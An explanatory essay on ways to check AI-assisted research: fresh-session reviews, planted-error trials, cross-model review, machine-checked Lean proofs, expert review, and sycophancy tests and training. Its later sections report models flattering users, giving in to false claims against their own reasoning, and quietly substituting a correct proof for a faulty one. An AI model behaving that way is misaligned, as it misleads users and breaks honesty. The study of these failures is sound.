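The trials so far support using a fresh conversation for a second look, but they do not show that this reliably beats a single review in the original conversation. Even the best reviewers missed many errors.

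### The procedure

1. Export only the artifact, together with the data, definitions and sources it relies on.
2. Open a new session without history or stored memory.
3. Ask neutral questions about the work.
4. Check each finding before accepting it.
5. Revise the work, changing only what the checks support.

The library volunteer would export the draft paper and the spreadsheet but leave out the chat. The draft has to state the definition of a rebound in full, or the reviewer won't be able to challenge it. The volunteer would also need to turn off stored memory and start the new session outside any project folder that contains earlier drafts.

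The wording of the request matters too. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work suggesting that models agree more readily when users state their beliefs.

| Leading request | Neutral request |
|---|---|
| "I've discovered that library visits rebound after a slump, and 45 museums confirm it. Can you check my paper before I submit it?" | "Do the data in this paper justify its main conclusion? For each problem, quote the passage, explain what is wrong and suggest a way to check it. If you find no problems, say so." |

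The leading request reveals which answer the user hopes for and presents the museums as confirmation. "Find the fatal flaw in this paper" is also leading, because a model may invent a flaw to satisfy it. Another useful neutral question is "What data would have made each result come out differently?" The volunteer could ask this even if they had no doubts about the definition. For the rebound, the correct answer is that no data could have changed the result.

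Step 4 is there because many findings will be wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that searches for possible errors first and then checks each one separately, on the theory that testing a specific objection is easier than finding one. A user can check a finding by redoing a calculation or opening a cited source. If a finding is hard to check by hand, the user can give another new session just the disputed claim and its evidence. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on a team of AI agents, recommends this kind of narrow check and warns that a checker of similar ability that solves the whole problem again can introduce its own errors.

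### A trial with 150 planted errors

The main test of this method is a trial called Cross-Context Review. Song (2026) audited the trial's records and then reanalysed its results in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. The figures here are from that corrected analysis.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each: one factual error, one contradiction, one problem that would appear in real use, one passage that readers could misunderstand and one omission. For example, one error made a function for counting business days include Saturdays, and another credited a technical standard to the wrong company.

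The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program then matched the model's findings to the planted errors. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the review reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Where the review took place | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
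| New session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review scored significantly higher than a second review in the original session (adjusted p = 0.011). Its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The single review found slightly more of the planted errors than the fresh review but raised more false alarms. So someone who has already asked for one review in a conversation has some reason to get the next one in a fresh conversation, but the trial does not show that the first review would have been better there too.

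### What the audit changed

The first version of the trial's report claimed, based on the first of the three runs, that fresh review beat all three alternatives. The revised version averages the runs and leaves out one run of single same-session reviews, because a script used to create the result files already contained 92% of that run's findings word for word. Song could not confirm that these findings were the model's unedited output. Leaving the run out raised the average for single same-session review from 24.5% to 27.1%, which removed most of the fresh session's lead.

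| F1 in each run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Original session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Original session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The revised report describes the fresh review's advantage over a second same-session review as robust, but nearly all of it comes from the first run. In the other two runs, the fresh review led by only about one point on average.

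The second same-session review may also have scored lower because of its prompt rather than because of the conversation. The prompt asked the model to check everything again but to focus on parts it had not mentioned before, so a model that followed it would have had less reason to repeat the errors it had already found.

Language also complicates the comparison. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the conversations they belonged to, while many of the fresh reviews were in English, including 20 of the 30 in the first run. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh reviews. But the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted the errors that English reviews found.

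The program could also count a finding as correct if it pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem. It counted every real error that nobody had planted as a false alarm, so the true precision may be higher than the table shows.

Another weakness is that a general request for errors may leave the references unchecked, as happened with the report itself. A model wrote the first draft, and a fresh session found 15 errors in it, two of them critical mismatches between the numbers in the summary and those in the results. That session checked the numbers, logic and structure, but not whether the cited authors were real. A later session that concentrated on the references found wrong author names in 7 of the 15 references. Three listed invented co-authors and four had wrong initials.

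### When another round is worth it

A follow-up used the same 30 artifacts to test whether more rounds of review would help. An average single fresh review reported 9.3 findings and detected 53% of the five planted errors, or 2.65 of them:

recall = 2.65 / 5 = 53%

precision = 2.65 / 9.3 ≈ 28%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 37%

The published averages for precision and F1 are slightly higher, at 30% and 37.6%, probably because they average the scores of individual reviews instead of using average counts. A user would have had about nine findings to check, including fewer than three distinct planted errors, about five false alarms, and some apparent repeats of errors already on the list. The review would have missed nearly half of the planted errors.

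This recall is about twice the 27% in the first trial, although both trials used the same artifacts. The follow-up's matching program was better adapted to Korean word endings, which may explain part of the difference, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

A second round raised recall from 53% to as much as 62%, but precision fell from 30% to about 20%. The best two-round version had an F1 of 30.3%, so the follow-up concluded that one round is best. Song later summarised the follow-up as showing no improvement in recall, which does not match its figures.

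The conclusion that one round is best depends on how F1 weighs mistakes. The score can also be written as

F1 = 2 × errors found / (2 × errors found + errors missed + false alarms)

so a missed error lowers it exactly as much as a false alarm does. For many users, those costs are very different. In the best two-round version, the second round found about 0.4 more planted errors per artifact and added 3.3 false alarms, or about eight false alarms for each extra error. If it takes ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra error costs about 80 minutes of checking. That is too much for a typing mistake in a set of slides. It would be a bargain for the volunteer, who is about to submit a paper and write a funding proposal based on it.

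The follow-up attributes the extra false alarms to pressure to report something new once the real errors have run out. But nearly half of the planted errors remained after the first round, so it is more likely that the model had run out of errors it could detect. Some reviewers also saw the questions and answers from the first round and began to criticise that exchange instead of the artifact.

Instead of a second round, a user can run several independent reviews. The follow-up ran three fresh reviews and kept only the findings that appeared in at least two, which gave an F1 of 39.3%. Requiring agreement works well for a user who wants few false alarms, but it can discard the most important finding. Suppose each review has an independent one-in-three chance of catching the faulty definition in the library paper. The chance that at least one of three reviews catches it is 70%, but the chance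 that two or more do is only 26%, lower than the 33% chance for a single review. A user who fears one serious mistake is better off reading the findings that appeared in only one review too.

The follow-up's figures may also change. In October 2026, Song cited the corrected version of the first trial but still the original version of the follow-up.

### A different model as reviewer

Song then gave the same artifacts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3%, but this was not significantly above the 28.6% for a fresh session with Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so using a different model does not always improve the review.

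The clearest benefit came from combining two models. In the first run, a fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Only 35 errors were in both lists, so together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. Both pairs took two reviews, so the difference isn't just due to a second attempt. Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total by only 1.3 percentage points.

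GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts where every review worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. Across runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors. When Song made a similar comparison with published data from another project, mixing models made no detectable difference.

The best reviewer may depend on the kind of work. Claude scored highest on the code it had written but lowest on the tutorials. This gives the library volunteer a tentative reason to choose a different model, since the draft is closer to a tutorial than to code.

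A different model also raises false alarms of its own. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the false alarms in this experiment reflected the reviewer's own training. Most of these claimed that some feature or tool did not exist, possibly because it was newer than the reviewer's training data. The user also can't rely on the reviewer's severity ratings, since the outside models labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

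Two independent studies examined reviews whose findings nobody checked. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 coding problems, then review their own and each other's programs. The reviewer saw only the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to return a final program. The table shows how many programs passed the tests.

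| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's failing programs but broke 13 that worked. In one case it replaced a sound method with one that failed. The reviewer's changes went straight into the final program, whereas a user who followed the procedure above would have tested each objection first. The results suggest that the reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model, because GPT-5.5's programs improved even when GPT-5.5 reviewed them.

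In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave a small Gemini model 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and the original model revised each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Precision | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 69% | 58% |
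| gpt-oss-20b, from another developer | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 96% | 64% |

The same-model reviewer caught more errors, but only the other reviewer raised the score significantly above 52%. The difference between the two final scores was not significant. The original model ignored 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections, but in the other three cases it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Here a model was too harsh on its own work, whereas the usual worry is that it will be too lenient.

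Neither study included a review in the original conversation, so neither can show how much the fresh session contributes. No one seems to have independently replicated that comparison with planted errors. The closest support is Khullar and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 distinguished its working code from its failing code better in a new conversation.

### What a fresh session cannot remove

A new session has the same training as the old one. In *QED*, a system that writes mathematical proofs, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) first used separate calls to one model to write and check proofs. The checker did not see the writer's reasoning but still often missed subtle flaws. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models approved wrong solutions more often when the text resembled what they would have written.

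More specific checks can help even when the model stays the same. The later version of QED checks the problem statement, the citations and the structure of a proof before going through its steps. With GPT-5.5 as both writer and checker, it accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and experts upheld all 17. That is a good result, but a checker with 10% of its acceptances wrong would still get 17 in a row right about one time in six. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives reasons such checks can work with an unchanged model. The checker has a narrower task, can look up or recalculate a specific claim, and can compare several attempts that disagree.

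The artifact can also carry over the old conversation's assumptions. The library draft, for example, is written as if the effect were established. Other details can influence a reviewer too. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes studies in which language models rated identical papers higher when they were attributed to elite institutions, and were swayed by invented citations and expert names. A user can remove names and endorsements before the review, but not the argument's framing.

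Removing too much context may leave the reviewer without necessary background that only the conversation contained. An and colleagues found that models sometimes proved an easier theorem than the one they had been asked to prove. Such a proof could be correct, so a reviewer who saw only the proof would have no reason to object. Their checker therefore compares the proof's problem statement with the original word by word. In the planted-error experiments, however, giving reviewers the original request did not clearly help. A sensible compromise is to have one session review the artifact alone, then have another check whether the artifact answers the original question.

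A fresh session can still agree with whoever submits the work. If the reviewer objects to the definition and the volunteer spends ten messages defending it, the new session will have a history of its own. It would be better to test the objection outside the chat, for example by shuffling the visitor numbers. Users can also keep opening sessions until one approves. If each review independently has a 60% chance of approving a flawed draft, at least one of three will approve it 94% of the time. Users can avoid this by deciding on the number of reviews in advance and reading all of them.

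Real mistakes may also be harder to find than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tested AI systems for reviewing research papers, found that all of them did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had inserted. A planted error usually changes one passage in an otherwise sound document, so the rest of the text may contradict it. Nothing in the library paper contradicts the faulty definition, because the volunteer and the model built everything else on it.

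## Checks that bring in outside evidence

In a fresh-context review, a language model still judges a document that a language model helped write. Other checks use outside evidence, such as a measurement, a published paper or the output of a program that checks proofs. A check is stronger evidence the less the conversation could have influenced its result.

### Why independence matters

If a reviewer approves most flawed drafts, its approval is little evidence that a draft is sound. A check also provides little evidence when the user's hopes can affect its result, and none when the conversation guarantees a pass.

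New data do not always count as outside evidence. The library volunteer's museum figures were new, but the definition from exchange 2 had already determined what they would show.

| Check | Where the result comes from | How the conversation can still affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program that applies fixed rules | The choice of what to prove |
| New experiment or held-out data | Measurements that nobody has looked at yet | The definitions and the choice of analysis |
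| Reading the cited source | A text that already existed | The choice of source |
| Domain expert | Knowledge gained elsewhere | The way the user presents the work |
| Critical prompt | Another reply from a language model | The wording, the document and any stored memory |

The table is ordered by how hard each result is to influence, starting with the hardest, not by usefulness. For example, no program can prove that library visitors are loyal, but a statistician might spot the faulty definition in a minute. The volunteer could also quickly check whether a paper the chatbot cited used "rebound" in the same sense. But the chatbot picked that paper, so the volunteer should also search for work that disagrees.

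### A guide for people who think they have made a breakthrough

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a guide on the forum LessWrong, combines several of these checks for people who believe they have made a scientific discovery with a chatbot's help. It begins with warning signs: the chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory switched on; the user has not published peer-reviewed research in the field; and the theory often has its own new terminology. The chatbot may also have told the user that their scepticism shows the idea is valid.

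The library inquiry shows some of these signs, since it ran for ten exchanges and has a newly named "rebound effect". A real discovery could show them too, so the guide treats them as a reason to check the inquiry in three steps.

Step 1 is a fresh-context review with some additions. The user opens a leading model that has never seen the project, ideally from a new account, and decides in advance how much weight to give its answer. Using the suggested prompt, the user asks whether the work is valid and novel and whether the mathematics is correct, without revealing that the project is their own. The user also mentions that some people do interesting research with language models while others only believe they do, and asks which is the case here. The model has to keep several hypotheses open, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the project's author.

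If the new model's answer is critical, the guide warns against showing it to the original chatbot, because a chatbot that has already misled the user will probably produce a convincing reply to the criticism. The user can ask the new model how to fix the problems, but in a long discussion it may start agreeing with the user too.

Step 2 is an experiment, which eggsyntax considers more important than step 1. The user states a specific, measurable hypothesis and designs an experiment that should fail if the hypothesis is false. Before collecting data, the user preregisters the experiment by filing a dated record of the prediction and planned analysis.

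Recording the analysis matters because a chatbot can try many of them in a few minutes. If each has a 5% chance of producing a striking result by accident, the chance that at least one of 20 independent analyses does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A user who reports only the striking one is presenting a result that the conversation selected, even though the data are real.

Step 3 is to ask other people for feedback. The user writes the shortest, clearest version of the idea, links to the review, the preregistration and the data, and asks politely. The guide allows one sentence on why the result matters. Scientists receive so many claimed breakthroughs that a long passage about importance makes them less likely to take the work seriously.

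The guide therefore starts with the quickest check, which is also the easiest to influence. This order makes sense if the user treats step 1 mainly as a way to find problems. Approval at that stage justifies running the experiment but doesn't replace it.

### Objections in the guide's comments

Step 1 did not always produce criticism when readers tried it. One reader submitted an old draft of their own, which argued that aging extends lifespan and which they described as crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. In reply, eggsyntax called the prompt imperfect and planned to drop Gemini from the recommended models. Another reader had GPT-5 Pro compare a very long AI-written text with several well-known essays, and it ranked the AI text first. A different prompt led to the verdict that the text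 was a crank's work. These were one-off trials of models that now have successors, but they suggest how much the answer can depend on the model and the prompt's wording.

One commenter objected to deciding in advance how much weight to give the answer, and thought users should engage with the model's arguments instead. The reply was that people with a false breakthrough have usually had feedback on the details but not on whether the whole project holds up, and that without a prior commitment they can easily dismiss an unwelcome answer. The volunteer could do both by deciding beforehand to stop work on the draft until they have tested any serious objection, without committing to believe it.

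Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, disagreed with step 2 because a lot of science doesn't proceed from a hypothesis to an experiment. Researchers also build equipment, explore data and look for simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones. Steiner would ask whether the person knows the state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists, for example by comparing it with existing data. The guide's author largely agreed, but worried that readers with a false breakthrough would assume that any exception applied to them. Steiner is right about science in general, but the volunteer is making a claim about visitor numbers, which is empty unless some possible numbers would contradict it.

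Other commenters noted that a result can be correct and new without interesting anyone, as Gans learned from his referees. One suggested asking a model with a search tool "Is there prior art?" instead of "Is this novel?", because models are more likely to call an idea novel than to report that a search found nothing.

The guide offers advice, and its author tried the prompt on a number of projects but doesn't report testing whether people who follow the steps are more likely to abandon false ideas or keep true ones.

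### Habits that catch drift early

Someone may have spent weeks on a theory by the time they need the guide. Some simple habits could reveal a mistake sooner. These habits are also advice, though experiments indirectly support some of them. The best-tested principle behind them is to get correct answers from outside the conversation. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, getting such answers made people rely less on a bad assistant.

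The most useful habit is probably to write down what would refute the idea before looking at the results. After exchange 2, the volunteer would have had to complete the sentence "I will give up this idea if the spreadsheet shows…". No visitor numbers could have completed it under that definition, and the volunteer would have found this out before having a result to defend.

A request for the strongest counterexample works best when it asks for something concrete. A model can answer "What are the weaknesses?" with remarks about the seasons and small branches. But if the volunteer asks it to invent visitor figures for a library that doesn't rebound, it can offer only oddities, such as a library whose records stop at its lowest month. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, counterexamples lowered people's confidence, but the researchers had told the chatbot to contradict people, so the result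 doesn't show how well an ordinary request for counterexamples works.

A commenter on the guide described once thinking they had solved P versus NP, a famous problem about whether certain hard puzzles have fast solutions. They had found a way to turn a hard puzzle into an easy one, and marvelled at how easily they could solve it. Later they realised that turning the easy puzzle's solution back into a solution of the original was as hard as solving the original. Converting one small puzzle, solving it, and trying to convert the solution back would probably have revealed this.

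Restating the argument without the AI is another way to find weak points. The volunteer could close the chat, explain the rebound effect to a friend from memory, and note every step where they want to look something up. At those steps, they have relied on the model rather than their own understanding.

An assumption log records where each premise came from. After exchange 5, the volunteer's might look like this:

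| Assumption | Who introduced it | Source | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly visitor numbers are accurate | User | Spreadsheet | Spot-checked |
| A rebound is the rise from the lowest month to the next | User, exchange 2 | None | No |
| Loyal visitors cause the rebound | Model, exchange 5 | None | No |

The second row matters most, and it has no source. People remember poorly which ideas were their own, and automatic summaries lose information. These are good reasons to keep a written record, but they don't show that people who keep one make fewer mistakes.

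Cooling-off periods and set stopping points both interrupt the work. After a year of mistakes, one economist, Gans, began waiting a month before releasing a paper. A stopping point works best if the user sets it before starting, because then it doesn't depend on how well the conversation seems to be going. For example, the volunteer could decide not to start any draft until they have the result of one check made outside the chat.

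### A proof that a computer can check

Preregistered experiments do not quite make sense in pure mathematics, as eggsyntax acknowledges, but mathematicians have a check that is even harder to influence. A person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. If a step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing the conversation behind it was.

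The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used Lean in this way while working on the equations of fluid flow with a lot of help from AI. They wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in a finite time. In September 2026 they announced that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, for several equations including the Euler equations for frictionless fluids.

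In a post that month, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that the method builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections, which the existing flow then amplifies. Each round depends on the rounds before it, so a wrong estimate near the beginning could undermine everything that follows. A tired reader may miss an error like that in a long AI-written argument, but Lean applies the same test to every line. Events forced the authors to publish before they had finished reworking the text, but Lean had already checked the arguments.

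By 20 November they had gone further. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new results in order of how well mathematicians have "digested" them.

| Result | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| The Euler equations can blow up without an outside force (with Matei Coiculescu) | Readable by people | Yes |
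| The Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can too | Strategy clear, but still needs a proper write-up | Yes |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers (Alpöge, with an internal AI model) | None | Yes, and enormous |

The Euler result is a good example of a long AI-assisted inquiry that others can trust. The models may have made many mistakes along the way, but a mistake in the final proof would have made the check fail. Readers can also follow the argument. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, mathematicians have a proof but not yet an explanation, and Tao expects digesting it to take some time.

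Allan Brooks, by contrast, relied for weeks on ChatGPT's assurances that his formula was right. ChatGPT could just as easily have falsely told him that Lean had verified the formula, so someone has to run the check outside the chat. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, describes how much work that can take. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician declined to make any claims about the 13 million lines of code before seeing them pass Lean's check. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent the mathematician a machine with 96 processor cores.

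### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk". Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive. Lean accepts that version as well-formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

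Someone would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, the volunteer could get a correct Lean proof that the month after the lowest month is never lower than it. That is true of any list of numbers, so the proof provides no evidence about libraries.

Sometimes the formal statement covers something other than the main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw the words "with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

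Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can be a large job. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

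Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may differ from the one Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the check had passed could have gone on believing the faulty proof.

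Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's separate proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. For one estimate, the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five, so the Lean version proves less. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But anyone who uses the paper's estimate elsewhere is relying on something Lean has not checked. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) similarly found that the final statement of Anthropic's proof was right, but some intermediate results did not match the papers they came from. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error.

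Lean itself can also have bugs. Xena mentions one in 2026 that affected soundness, the guarantee that Lean accepts only valid proofs. This is a much smaller worry for most users than proving the wrong statement.

### Expert reviewers and the flood of papers

Judging whether a definition is sensible or a theorem is the intended one usually takes someone who knows the subject. AI has made such people harder to reach by adding to the work waiting for them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules, STOC's public list has 1,665. Submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference that screened for invented references, tripled in a year to 60,000.

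STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If every paper needed three readings and the members did them all, each would have about 50 papers to read, up from 24. Outside reviewers share the work, but they come from the same limited group of specialists.

The organisers are concerned about quality as well as volume. AI tools can now help people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them, and those authors could not answer questions at the conference. The 2027 rules limit each person to five papers, make the papers public and require authors to give their names. Everyone, including reviewers, may use language models. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantial use and allows the committee to reject a paper without full review if its central ideas are too hard to find.

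Authors also have to explain their work on video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* calls for 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible and speaking. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The organisers call the rules an experiment, and reviewing for 2027 is still under way, so it is too early to know whether the rules work.

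An expert's approval is also less reliable when a paper looks technically correct. Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes an article in *Physics Letters B* that grew out of an idea from GPT-5. The article passed peer review, but the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim concluded after spending some time with it that it was wrong. In the comments, one reader thought it harsh to call the paper nonsense, but another defended the word, arguing that the paper set out to show one thing but used criteria for something else. If so, the mistake resembles the library volunteer's, and a reviewer who checked only the calculations would have missed it.

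A third commenter reported that a large publisher's journal had used AI to generate a referee report. An author who receives such a report may mistake another reply from a language model for an expert's opinion.

The STOC video addresses a different problem. It tests whether authors understand their work, and people can fully understand an argument whose premise is wrong. The volunteer followed every step of the library inquiry and could give a clear 20-minute talk about the rebound effect. Someone at a live talk might ask what result would have counted against the effect, but viewers of a recording can't ask the speaker anything.

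## What chatbot makers do to limit the problem

People who are already sure of a result have little reason to do the work of checking it outside the chat, but chatbot makers can still reach them. Makers can train models to agree less, detect trouble during a conversation, prompt users to take a break or start again, and limit what carries over between sessions. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, truthful chatbots and warnings to users did not remove the danger, so makers also have to reduce how much their models agree with users.

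### Training models to agree less

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000, each from a different user, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used a Claude model to check these for sycophancy, based on whether the chatbot was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The model found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

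Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Anthropic gives this as one reason for Claude's high rate of sycophancy when the subject was relationships, where users pushed back in 21% of conversations, compared with 15% on other subjects. But if pushback has the same effect on every subject, the extra pushback would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point. Most of the difference between relationships and other subjects probably has another cause, perhaps that users give Claude only one side of a dispute.

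Anthropic then wrote made-up conversations about relationships with the same kinds of pressure, such as a flood of one-sided detail. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's guidelines. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and also improved on other kinds of advice.

Anthropic measured the improvement using conversations that people had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The new model received part of the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, and a grader judged what it wrote next. This test is harder than ordinary use, so the result does not mean that the rate in ordinary use fell from 25% to about 12%. The test is relevant to long inquiries because the model starts from a history that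 favours agreement.

However, the choice of conversations may make the newer model look better than it is. If some were Opus 4.6's own failures, a different model would tend to do better on them even if it were just as sycophantic overall, because such failures are partly due to chance. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the new training from the effects of other changes between the models.

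All these figures concern personal advice rather than research. The library volunteer never pushed back, and the model hardly praised anyone, so a grader looking for flattery and for giving in to pushback might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so their scores are not comparable. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page of benchmark results where lower scores are better, lists 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons at length. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. The seven headline safety points in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover subjects such as hacking, monitoring and high-risk requests, but not sycophancy. Google announced that Gemini 3 "shows reduced sycophancy", according to *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026), but the quoted claim includes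 no figure.

### Tests that last many turns

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models hold a correct position against a user who never gives in. A language model played the user and had to make a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. It could choose from 24 tactics, including emotional appeals and direct contradiction. The conversation ended early if the model under test stated the user's false belief or stereotype as a general truth. The table shows how often that happened, with 100 questions of each kind.

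| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include two to eight questions per model that it got wrong before the user applied any pressure.

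In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, but it gave in at turn 12, even though its reasoning had identified agreement as a lie. Tang and colleagues analysed cases where a model gave in, and where they could read its reasoning, 50 to 89% of the cases still contained the correct answer there, so teaching a model more facts would not fix this.

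These rates could not fall as conversations got longer, because a conversation counts as a failure from the first collapse onwards. They show that short tests miss many failures, but not that models weaken as a conversation goes on. Of the false beliefs that Claude Sonnet 5 was still resisting, it gave in on 34% during turns 6 to 10 and only 7% during turns 21 to 25. Counting only complete collapses also misses partial concessions. Keough (2026) criticises this weakness of pass-or-fail tests in *The Granularity Gap*.

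*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes the SPINE conversations as close to continuous cross-examination, and few users argue like that. The library inquiry had the opposite problem. The model accepted the definition at once, so nobody had to argue.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, tested ChatGPT in conditions closer to ordinary use. A language model again played the user, but research assistants copied its messages by hand into the ChatGPT website. The 14 opening messages included conspiracy theories, signs of mania and pseudoscientific ideas, and each conversation ran for 20 turns. Harmful behaviour, which included flattery, escalation, support for delusions and bad advice, was about three times as frequent per turn in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. But GPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn and was more often sycophantic than critical.

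The team also ran the conversations through the API that software developers use, which is how researchers usually test models. There, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as on the website. GPT-5, tested the same way, showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but in October helpful behaviour was far more common. A published score may therefore not describe the chatbot people use, or even the same named model a few weeks later.

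### Detecting a spiral while it is happening

OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged many of the messages in Allan Brooks's conversations. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the company had developed classifiers in research with MIT and made them public. When Adler ran these classifiers on a sample of the messages, they marked most as unwavering agreement. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

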